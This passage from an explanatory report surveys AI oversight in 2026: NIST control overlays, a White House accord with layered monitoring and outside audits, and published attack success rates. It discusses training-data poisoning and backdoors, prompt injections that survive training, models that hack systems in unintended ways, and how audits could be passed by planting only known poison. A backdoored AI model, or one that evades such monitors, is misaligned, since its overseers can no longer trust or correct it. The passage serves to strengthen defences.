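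Access limits don't stop the people who still have access, so an operator also needs the second approvals and independent logs described in the section on insiders.

### NIST's unfinished controls

NIST is working on more specific instructions. Its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, already includes separation of duties and programmes against insider threats. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a plan to adapt the catalogue to AI systems, including their training data, test data and model parameters. The plan also covers ordinary classifiers, because "super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for all AI.

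There will be separate overlays for predictive models, language-model assistants, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. The predictive overlay would suit the malware filter. The software company could use the assistant overlay, and might also need the single-agent overlay if its assistant sends emails.

In *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an outline from January, NIST said it intended to publish the first drafts by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June. The outline was still the newest document on the project page when NIST last updated the page on 20 October. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

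A second, broader NIST draft, the Cyber AI Profile, extends checks on suppliers to the provenance and integrity of their data, according to the National Law Review, which therefore advises companies to review their policies more often. Policy reviews can improve the rules for accepting data, but they don't replace checking the data.

### The White House accord

The largest American developers made a separate set of promises on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft is not among these companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

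The accord has four layers. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor independently assesses the controls, and a committee of the board oversees everyone involved.

The commitments quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) mention cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", but not data integrity, poisoning or the provenance of training data. Mascellino connects the phrase about hacking to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. Confirmed poisoning of leading models is much rarer, which may help explain why the commitments don't mention it.

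A company could still treat a backdoor as an alignment failure and include it in the first layer. The choice matters because the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". If a company has no control against poisoned data, an auditor could approve all its existing controls without examining the training data.

In December, the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists three tasks for 31 December 2026: forming an internal safety team, hiring an outside auditor, and announcing a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due on 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before the companies have decided what the audits should measure, and the audits have no completion date.

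The commitment to board oversight is weaker. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January. Such a committee could help guard against a dishonest executive, provided the executive can't choose its members or decide what the auditor sees.

### What companies publish about their own tests

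Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already publish attack success rates for adversarial inputs. Google DeepMind's results are especially informative because they include new attacks that still worked after it trained Gemini to resist injections.

Published results on poisoning often don't measure whether deployed products are poisoned. Microsoft's researchers, for example, tested their scanner on models known to be poisoned, so the results are evidence about the scanner, not about Microsoft's products.

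For poisoning, a customer or auditor would need results from the company's own pipeline. The table shows how such evidence differs from a record that a control exists:

| Control | Record that it exists | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | A dated test report | Attack success rate, number of independent attempts, and whether the attackers knew the defence |
| Data scan | A log showing that every batch went through the scan | Detection rate on secretly planted samples, with the false alarm rate |
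| Provenance log | A named source for every file | A second engineer rebuilds the dataset and gets the same hash |
| Approval by two people | Two names beside every change | The second person rejects faulty changes planted as a test |
| Live monitoring | An alarm with a written threshold | Time from a planted attack to a response by a person |

Companies have a legitimate reason not to publish their full test results. An attacker who knew which planted samples a scan had missed could copy them. But a company can publish its detection rate, the number of samples and the date of the test without releasing the samples, and give the auditor the rest. The auditor should also choose some of the samples, because a company that chooses them all can pass by planting only poison it already knows how to find.
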